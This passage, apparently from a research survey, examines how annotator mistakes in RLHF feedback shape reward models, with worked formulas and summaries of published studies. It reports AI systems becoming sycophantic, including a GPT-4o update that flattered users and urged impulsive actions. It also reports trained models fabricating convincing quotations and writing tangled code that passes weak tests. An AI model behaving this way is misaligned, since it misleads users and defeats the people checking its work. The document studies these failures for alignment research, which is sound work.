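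These two studies show that annotators make many mistakes, but not that the mistakes tend in the same direction. Many may be lapses of attention. The experiment on tone is better evidence of systematic error, because it links the errors annotators missed to a feature that training can easily increase. Annotators also prefer answers that agree with the user, and training can easily increase agreement too.

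### Labels that annotators might not stand by

Consistency tests show whether people would give the same label again. Ghafouri and colleagues found frequent reversals in the PRISM dataset and also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. The same person's ratings of two wordings of the same request differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

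In PluriHarms, swings like these did not cancel out across annotators, because the less consistent annotators were also more permissive. The more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

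According to the paper's abstract, this filtering shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but in the analysis that figure is the difference between the more and less consistent halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. That is still a large effect for what a developer might consider routine data cleaning.

It is less clear that the consistent annotators' ratings are closer to people's considered views. The scale may explain part of the pattern, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A lenient annotator may also be weighing each case separately. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by hiring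 different people.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold the preferences they report. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. Four times per participant, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen a sensible explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

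The 91% probably overstates how little people cared. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the text, and 40% of them showed some sign of awareness during or after the task. The result still suggests that many preferences are weak. Weak preferences on their own produce mostly random errors, and this experiment gives no reason to think the errors are systematic.

### Reward models that depart from their labels

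Random errors in the labels can cause systematic errors in a reward model. Wu trained reward models on a standard preference dataset with some of the labels randomly reversed. As the share of reversed labels rose from zero to half, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. The scores favored longer answers even at one half, where the labels contain no information about quality and the scores should have been arbitrary.

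A developer might not notice the damage from wrong labels. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers fell by half once 16% of labels were wrong for a small model, or 33% for a larger one. Reversing 30% of labels did limited harm when the pairs had a clear winner, but nearly destroyed the signal when the pairs were close. People are probably most likely to choose carelessly on close pairs.

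In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how far models' preferences differ from people's on five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate it while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

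The models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations, where random choice would give about 50%. Among the reward models, the rate was above 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

On jargon, these reward models tracked neither beliefs nor facts. Adding jargon was meant to leave an answer's content unchanged, so it didn't make the answer any truer, and people mostly didn't prefer the rewritten version. Some of the measured conflict between the models and people must come from disagreement among the people themselves, since a majority vote of three is a noisy standard. The participants were also not the annotators who had labeled the training data, and the exaggerated answers may not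 resemble ordinary ones.

The training data suggests how a weak tendency among annotators can become a consistent rule in a reward model. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the original annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model that matched this rate, using no other information about the answers, would score the one with jargon higher by ln(0.544/0.456) ≈ 0.18. The gap is small, but the model would favor jargon in every pair that was otherwise equal. Annotators may have chosen those answers because experts had written them or because they were more thorough. But the models still scored jargon higher in the rewritten pairs, where it was the only difference between the answers.

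Bharadwaj and colleagues partly fixed the problem by adding training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was rejected. Conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The improvement was mostly on vagueness and jargon, and conflict rose slightly for list formatting and agreement with the user. Developers can write such pairs only for biases they already know about.

A reward model can also fail to match the labels it was trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model trained on 160,800 comparisons published by Anthropic. In 26% of these pairs, the model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator had rejected. In 8% of all pairs, the model had scored the annotator's preferred answer higher before it was trained on this dataset, but scored it lower afterwards.

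Some of the reward model's mismatches with annotators may be improvements. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo judge which answers were more helpful or harmless. It agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched them both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where it matched them neither time. So two models trained by different groups often took the same side against the annotator. Either the labels were mistaken or the models shared a bias, and the study can't fully separate these explanations. All 26% of the mismatches count as failures if the reward model is meant to reproduce annotators' judgments, but if it is meant to be correct, the count depends on who was right in each case.

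### Why common repairs strengthen a shared mistake

The simplest standard way to clean up labels is to collect several per pair and take the majority, which makes a misconception held by 70% of annotators even more likely to determine the label. More elaborate methods estimate each annotator's reliability, but usually from agreement with other annotators.

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known of these methods in 1979. A simplified version first treats the majority answer to each question as correct. It then estimates each annotator's accuracy a from how often they match these answers, and recounts the votes, weighting each person's by ln(a/(1 − a)). Because the recount may change some answers, the method repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.

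Suppose seven generalists and three astronomers answer 100 questions. All ten are right on 80 of them. On the other 20, the generalists share a misconception and only the astronomers are right. Measured against the majority, the generalists appear 100% accurate and the astronomers 80% accurate, when the reverse is true. If the method weights votes by the log-odds of this estimated accuracy, capped at 99%, each generalist's vote gets a weight of ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6 and each astronomer's a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.4. On the disputed questions, the false answer's lead grows from 7 to 3 to about 32 to 4. Further rounds change nothing, because the weighted vote picks the same answers as the original majority and so produces the same accuracy estimates.

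The method works well when annotators make mistakes independently, because a careless person then disagrees with the others more often than a careful one does. When annotators share a misconception, their mistakes are not independent. The developer could reveal the astronomers' skill by adding questions with known answers on which the misconception is common, but this requires an independent check on the facts. The method also needs several labels per pair and a record of who gave them, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets don't reliably identify annotators.

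Noise-robust losses leave the labels alone and change the training formula. Many of them assume that annotators accidentally reverse a share e of their choices. If a share t would choose an answer without such slips, the share p who actually choose it is

p = (1 − e)t + e(1 − t), which gives t = (p − e) / (1 − 2e).

In the seasons example, p is 0.7 for the distance explanation. If the developer assumes that e is 0.2, the formula gives t ≈ 0.83, and the score gap in favor of the false answer grows from 0.85 to 1.61. An e of 0.3 gives t = 1, so without slips everyone would choose the false answer, while an e of 0.7 gives t = 0, so nobody would. The same votes therefore support opposite conclusions depending on e, and the votes alone can't be used to determine e. Developers normally assume that e is below one half, which amounts to assuming that the majority is right.

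Wu similarly criticizes these losses for needing errors with a pattern that an algorithm can identify and correct. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a richer statistical model could in principle fit the patterns they found. But they object that someone with no opinion and someone whose opinion depends on the wording need different treatment, which extra noise parameters don't provide.

### Answers that are more popular than people predict

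When only a minority knows the right answer, its members often know that most people will disagree with them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this to find correct answers that lose the vote. They ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer, then pick the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

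In one study, most people said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, presumably because it is a large and famous city in the state. The capital is Harrisburg. People who know this tend to expect others to get it wrong, while those who think it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree.

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule with a model in which people reason perfectly from limited evidence. Two thirds of people say yes in the actual world. If Philadelphia really were the capital, 20 in 21 (about 95%) would say yes. Everyone knows both of these figures but not which world they live in, and before considering their own evidence they give a probability of 7/12 to Philadelphia being the capital. A person whose evidence points to yes then becomes more confident, by Bayes' rule:

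(7/12 × 20/21) / (7/12 × 20/21 + 5/12 × 2/3) = 2/3.

Someone who votes yes is 2/3 sure of that answer, so they expect the share of yes votes to be 2/3 × 95% + 1/3 × 67% ≈ 86%. Someone who votes no is 5/6 sure of that answer, so they expect 1/6 × 95% + 5/6 × 67% ≈ 71%. Since two thirds of people vote yes, the average prediction is about 81%. The actual share is 67%, so yes gets fewer votes than people predicted and no gets more, and the rule correctly picks no.

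The next table compares this with a question whose true answer is yes, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In the model, people start out giving a probability of 1/3 that it is, and only one in six would say yes if it weren't.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those voting no | 83% | 83% |
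| Average predicted share of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer to both and get one wrong. Only the predictions differ. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec says that crowds often err because some evidence is widely known while other evidence is concentrated in small groups, rather than because of noise.

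Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting overall and 48% fewer on state capitals. The reduction was only 14% on general knowledge, where people's predictions of the vote were mostly close to an even split and so added little information to the votes themselves.

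The rule can't supply knowledge that the group lacks. If the available evidence is misleading, the rule picks the answer that best fits it. The rule also fails when people predict badly. Suppose 70% of annotators choose the distance explanation of summer and predict that 80% of people will agree with them. If the other 30% realize that the misconception is common and predict 60%, the average prediction is 74%. The explanation's actual share of 70% is below that, so the rule picks the true answer. But if the other 30% assume that everyone learned about the Earth's tilt at school and predict only 30%, the average drops to 65% and the rule picks the false answer. It also picks the false answer if everyone finds the prediction too hard and guesses 50%.

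People who understand the rule can also manipulate it by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying people according to a formula that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

To apply the rule in RLHF, a developer would have to ask several annotators an extra question about each pair of responses, and should do so only when the comparison involves a factual question. Annotators would also need to judge the factual claim separately from tone and length. The rule is most promising for disputed facts that some annotators know and no verifier can check.

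### Giving less weight to labels that look biased

Psychologists have described many situations in which people reliably make the same mistake. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

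Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose using an AI judge to find labels that reflect such biases and reducing their influence. For each label, the judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The method then multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by

m = σ(k(θ − D)),

where θ sets the level of D at which m falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. This m works like the multiplier for annotators' competence, except that it applies to a single label. An annotator who avoids the bias on a tricky question therefore keeps their full influence.

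Suppose three labels on a pair favor the biased answer and one favors the correct answer. Ordinary training gives the biased answer a lead of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If k = 10, θ = 0.5, and the judge assigns D = 0.9 to the biased choices and 0.1 to the correct one, the multipliers are about 0.02 for each biased label and 0.98 for the correct one. The best fit then gives the correct answer a lead of about 2.9. The correct answer wins only if its label has more than three times the multiplier of each biased label, so the biased answer still wins if the judge gives every choice the same D.

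Horter and colleagues tested the method on thousands of multiple-choice questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of cognitive bias. They simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. After ordinary training, a language model gave the correct answer only 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. With the adjusted labels it reached 67.6%, and it still reached 53.5% when five out of six labels were biased.

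The gains depended heavily on how well the judge detected each kind of bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for every kind it detected over 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds on which it did little better than guessing. The researchers also used a small set of examples with known answers to reverse the judge's verdicts on kinds of bias where it was usually wrong, and they used known answers to choose k and θ. The method therefore needs some outside information about what is correct. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well on labels from real annotators.

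Horter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system risks paternalism when it decides which of people's stated preferences to discount, but they defend the practice for biases that psychologists have studied for decades. Their defense is strong for the Linda problem, where logic determines the answer, and weaker for a preference such as avoiding losses, which a person might endorse after thinking it over. The belief that Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons isn't a bias in reasoning. To discount this belief, the AI system would have to know that it is false, and a developer with such a system could use it to check the answers directly.

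## How annotator error becomes sycophancy

Annotators usually see the user's message along with the two answers they are comparing. If the user wrote that summer is hot because the Earth is closer to the Sun, one answer may agree and the other may correct the mistake. Some annotators favor the answer that agrees because they share the belief, and others because correcting someone seems rude. Either way, they teach the reward model to favor agreement. A language model trained with that reward model can then become sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with a user's stated or implied view even when that view is false.

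### Early evidence from labels and reward models

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found this behavior in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user challenged a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by as much as 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. Those assistants are long out of date, but the study is still useful because the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, could examine labels, a reward model and a training run together.

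"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, then fitted a model to predict annotators' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. If agreement raised that chance from 50% to 56%, training at β = 3 would turn an even split between agreeing and disagreeing answers into 67 to 33. Annotators also preferred truthful answers, which conflicts with their preference for agreement when the user is wrong.

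Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, including the belief that the Earth is closest to the Sun in summer. For each, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a correction. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time when the correction was a bare remark such as "That seems wrong to me." This result is less worrying than the figure suggests because the user learns nothing from such a remark. When the correction explained the error, the reward model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

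Crowdworkers without internet access also compared the agreeing answers with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the corrections, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. The agreeing answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had instructed a model to deceive the reader and kept its highest-scoring attempts. The result is therefore better evidence of how well people resist a skilled deceiver than of how they would label ordinary answers.

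Next, the researchers generated 4,096 answers to each misconception with a model told to mislead, and had the reward model pick the best. In this method, called best-of-N sampling, a larger N means stronger optimization. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have picked one only when no truthful answer was available, which was about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model ranked a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

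The results were mixed on more ordinary requests. Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made the assistant less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback to their tastes. It was somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

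In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 saved versions of open models from five families to find where sycophancy originates. Abandoning a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but it appeared in every version with later training. That later training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the finding doesn't show that reward models are the only cause.

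### When training raises agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimizing a reward increases sycophancy and when it reduces it. Take a request that contains a false belief, and let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. In the idealized solution, training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(βr) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting system's answers. Write E for an average over those same answers. The starting system agrees at a rate of E[A], and the trained system at a rate of E[A·exp(βr)] / Z. The difference is

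(E[A·exp(βr)] − E[A]·E[exp(βr)]) / Z = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z.

Z is always positive, so training raises agreement exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(βr) than corrections do.

If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers, the new share is

p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

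Suppose 30% of the starting system's answers agree with the user, the reward is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, and β = 1. Then m₁ = e ≈ 2.72 and m₀ = 1, and the new share is

0.3 × 2.72 / (0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7) ≈ 54%.

The same training has less effect on a system that rarely agrees to begin with, raising agreement from 1% to only 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting system confident in its own knowledge is nearly unaffected, but that this holds less well as optimization gets stronger. At β = 3, the system that started at 1% would agree 17% of the time.

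### Why a majority for agreement is not enough

The rewards come from annotators' choices, so the next step is to find which choices favor agreement. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer show which kind annotators prefer. For each of these pairs, Shapira and colleagues convert the share of annotators who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average the results. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

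A simple majority can point the other way. Imagine that four in five agreeing answers are tactful, and each beats a correction 65% of the time. The fifth is such blatant flattery that it wins only 5% of the time. Agreement wins 53% of mixed pairs overall, but the average log-odds are

0.8 × ln(0.65/0.35) + 0.2 × ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −0.09.

The few heavy defeats outweigh the many narrow wins, so agreeing answers have the lower mean reward.

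This should not reassure developers much, because the mean determines the direction of change only when optimization is weak. In the example, training reduces agreement when β is below about 0.1. Above that, the system drops blatant flattery and gives more tactful flattery, and agreement rises from a starting share of 30% to 39% at β = 1 and 69% at β = 3.

The reversal can also favor the truth. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which every agreeing answer scores 1, most corrections score 0 and a few corrections score much higher. If one correction in ten scores 3, agreement rises from 30% to 34% at β = 0.5 but falls to 7% at β = 2. A developer who wants to predict the effect of strong training therefore needs to look at the best-scoring answers of each kind, because average scores can mislead.

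Annotators can be biased toward answers that agree with the user without favoring one side of a debate. They might prefer answers that support gun control when the user supports it, and answers that oppose it when the user opposes it. A dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of user would look balanced, but the reward model could still learn to favor agreement.

### Tests on public reward models

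Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor agreement. They added a user's mistaken suggestion, or a challenge to a correct answer, to factual questions. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts.

They then applied best-of-N sampling to a different model's answers. As the theory had predicted, sycophancy increased with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the rest. The decrease may explain some of the mixed results from 2023. A model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

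The 30–40% figure is rough. The reward models had 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, fewer than those that developers of leading systems use. The instructions that produced agreement probably also made the responses warmer and more confident, and the reward models may have scored that style higher regardless of agreement. At least one prompt, about the assistant's favorite color, contained no false belief to correct. These problems affect the best-of-N test less, because it checks only whether the measured gap predicts what happens when responses are selected by reward.

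### A penalty for agreement

Once a developer knows the gap, they can subtract it. Suppose training deducts λ from the score of every answer that endorses a false belief. This multiplies m₁ by exp(−βλ). Agreement stays at its starting rate if exp(−βλ)·m₁ = m₀, which gives

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is already smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. In the example where 30% of answers agreed at first, a penalty of λ = ln(2.72/1) = 1 keeps agreement at 30% instead of letting it rise to 54%. When agreeing answers differ in score, the right penalty also depends on β. In the example with tactful and blatant flattery, the penalty is about 0.40 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 3, so a developer who trains harder has to recalculate it.

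Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all systems that endorse the false belief no more often than the starting system does, this correction produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. What the reward model learned about other qualities, such as clarity or detail, still affects how the system chooses among responses that correct the false belief.

The penalty only stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. A system that agreed with 30% of them before training still does so afterwards. Lowering that rate takes a larger λ; in the same example, setting λ to 2 would bring it down to about 14%. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value that holds agreement steady on average. This value will be too small for the most popular misconceptions and larger than necessary for others.

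To apply the penalty, a developer must judge whether an answer endorses the user's view and whether that view is false. Suppose a user correctly says that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, and the starting system agrees 90% of the time. If agreement again earns one extra point, training at β = 1 raises this to 96%. Mistakenly applying a penalty of 2 would instead lower it to 77%, teaching the system to contradict people who are right. Identifying false views requires the same outside knowledge as a factuality reward, so the penalty can't replace checking the facts.

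Agreement is also hard to detect, because an answer can support a false belief without saying "yes" if it mentions only the evidence for that belief. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) obtained an agreement signal from a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Shapira and colleagues report that subtracting this signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. They acknowledge that a system under stronger optimization might learn forms of agreement that the detector misses, and they have not tested their own version of the penalty in training.

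### Shared misconceptions and politeness

The penalty works the same way whatever the annotators' reasons, but a developer needs to know them to get better labels. Annotators who think summer comes from being nearer the Sun believe they are rewarding accuracy, so telling them not to reward flattery would change nothing. Evidence, a debate or a belief model might help. Annotators who know that the Earth's tilt causes summer but don't want the user to feel foolish already have the evidence. A belief model would correctly attribute their labels to kindness, so the corrected reward would still favor the false answer.

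When annotators favor agreement out of politeness, developers can offer them corrections that are kind as well as true, so they don't have to choose between the two. The reward model in Sharma and colleagues' study nearly always scored agreement above a curt correction, but it usually scored an explained correction above agreement. Developers can also instruct annotators to put accuracy first.

To estimate how much each motive contributes, a developer could show annotators the same two answers while varying the user's stated belief. Suppose 70% choose the distance explanation when the user believes it, but only 40% do when the user believes in the tilt. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.41. Their average, 0.22, measures the preference for the distance explanation regardless of what the user believes, which probably reflects annotators' own beliefs. Half their difference, 0.63, measures the tendency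 to agree with the user. This doesn't fully separate the motives, because annotators who are unsure about astronomy may take the user's statement as evidence.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also labels the answers. Suppose one person in five holds a misconception. If strangers label the answers according to their own beliefs, the true answer leads by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39. But nearly everyone who states the misconception in a request holds it. If 90% of them prefer the answer that agrees with it, the false answer leads by 2.20. If users judged their own conversations, their labels would therefore favor a false answer that only a fifth of people believe.

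This conjecture is plausible but untested. A direct test would have the people who wrote the requests and independent annotators label the same answers. If the conjecture holds, developers should be careful with data from websites such as Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers to their own questions, and with ratings that users give inside a chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

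OpenAI had trained on ratings of this kind shortly before its best-known problem with sycophancy. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday, April 27, the company changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

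The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not publish the weights, but hypothetical ones show how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal favors a correction by 1 point and user ratings favor agreement by 2. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, correction leads by 0.4. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, agreement leads by 0.2, and further training makes the system more sycophantic.

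OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the sycophantic version. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. A/B tests also measure what users like, so they can share the bias of a reward built from users' ratings.

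The episode is good evidence that a sycophantic update can pass tests based on user approval. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the problem, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and the company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This reasoning resembles the case for hindsight feedback, in which people judge advice after they know how it turned out.

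### Whether users prefer sycophantic answers

Studies from 2026 suggest that users like some agreement but don't keep wanting more. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to create four assistants: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one given no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first assistant was right 81.9% of the time, the one without special instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

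About 400 people then used one of the assistants, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. They found the accuracy-first assistant less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they rated the sycophantic assistants no better than the ordinary one. Which assistant people used did not significantly affect the quality of the finished emails or how often they changed their opinions.

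In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) also found no demand for extra sycophancy. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about things like investments and charitable giving, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the participant's initial leaning. For a more sycophantic version, the difference was 59 points, and participants rated that version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be about as agreeable as users want.

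They also found that talking to the ordinary chatbot moved people's choices away from their initial leanings by an average of 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the experts they surveyed had predicted the opposite. Participants' answers to questions with a correct solution improved slightly. The chatbot was flattering but also informative, so a sycophantic tone doesn't always make advice harmful.

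A third study found a clearer preference for agreement. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

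These results are consistent if people dislike an assistant that is noticeably less agreeable than the ones they are used to, but gain little from a more agreeable one. User ratings would then fall when a developer reduces sycophancy, even if they don't keep rising as it increases. Some of the dislike may be due to tone, since an assistant told to point out flaws may also sound cold. None of the three studies trained a model on its ratings, so they show what a reward based on those ratings might favor, but not what training on it would produce.

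### Wrong answers that become more convincing

A model can also learn to exploit annotators' mistakes without agreeing with anyone's stated view. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches a model to be right or only to seem right in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. For the stories, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because people checking code in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

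The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the story, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
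| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, people approved of more answers after training, although the answers were barely more accurate. The story model invented more believable quotations and statistics and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people thought of. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers fooled people far less often.

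Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training in the story experiments had little chance to reward correct answers. The reward models had no access to the story, and the model in training received only its opening, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to settle the answer in 86–88% of cases. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Because the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, the main way left to raise its score was to make its answers more convincing.

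They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories short again, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't explain everything that went wrong in the original setup.

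In the critique's LessWrong version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues replied that developers with limited computing power often truncate text, and that withholding the story from the reward model imitated people who have no time to read long sources. This is a reasonable model of some oversight. But the original paper presented its setup as standard practice without mentioning these limits, and a developer who noticed them would normally fix them.

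The critique does not invalidate the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. A model trained with a reward model that lacks the information to judge answers correctly can therefore learn to mislead real people, even when they have more information than the reward model had. This is close to the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues derived for annotators with a partial view. However, the evidence no longer supports the broader claim that ordinary RLHF does this even when the reward model could have recognized the right answer.

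The programming result is more reliable. Truncation affected about a third of the problems, and the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect. But the reward in that experiment came from two simple tests instead of a model of annotators' choices, so the result shows the danger of any check that is too easy to pass. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment or the human study, so we still don't know how often people would accept wrong answers from the repaired story model.

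## Whether beliefs and values can be told apart from feedback

After training, the story model in Wen and colleagues' study invented more believable quotations, and readers accepted more of its wrong answers. The obvious explanation is that the model fooled readers who wanted true answers, but readers who like confident prose and don't much care about accuracy could have given the same approval. The third view relies on explanations like the first, because a developer can correct a label for a false belief only after deciding that a false belief produced it. If feedback can't show which explanation is right, the correction depends on the developer's guess about what annotators want.

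### Any behavior fits many combinations of values and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone is never enough to separate beliefs from values. They model a person as a reward function R, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior. The planner includes everything that affects how values become behavior, such as false beliefs, biases and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R), and wants to infer R.

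The proof grants the observer complete knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, so more data can't help. Even then, any reward function fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behavior that the observer saw. Three of the pairs that fit are absurd but hard to exclude:

- The person values nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- The person values whatever they do and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so they never make a mistake.
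- The person hates whatever they do and always takes the worst action.

Every sensible explanation of behavior also has an opposite that predicts the same behavior. The opposite explanation reverses the sign of every value and assumes a planner that reverses the signs back before acting.

The toy formula for an annotator's pull toward the distance explanation, w(2q − 1) + v·s, has this property too. Here w is the weight on accuracy, q is the probability the annotator gives to that explanation, and v·s is the appeal of its readability. All four annotators in the table feel a pull of about 0.85 and would choose the false answer 70% of the time. The last column shows the pull each would feel if they knew the facts (q = 0).

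| Annotator | w | q | v·s | Pull if they knew the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about accuracy, probably mistaken | 2 | 0.71 | 0 | −2 |
| Cares less about accuracy, certain and mistaken | 0.85 | 1 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Knows the truth, likes the more readable answer | 1 | 0 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
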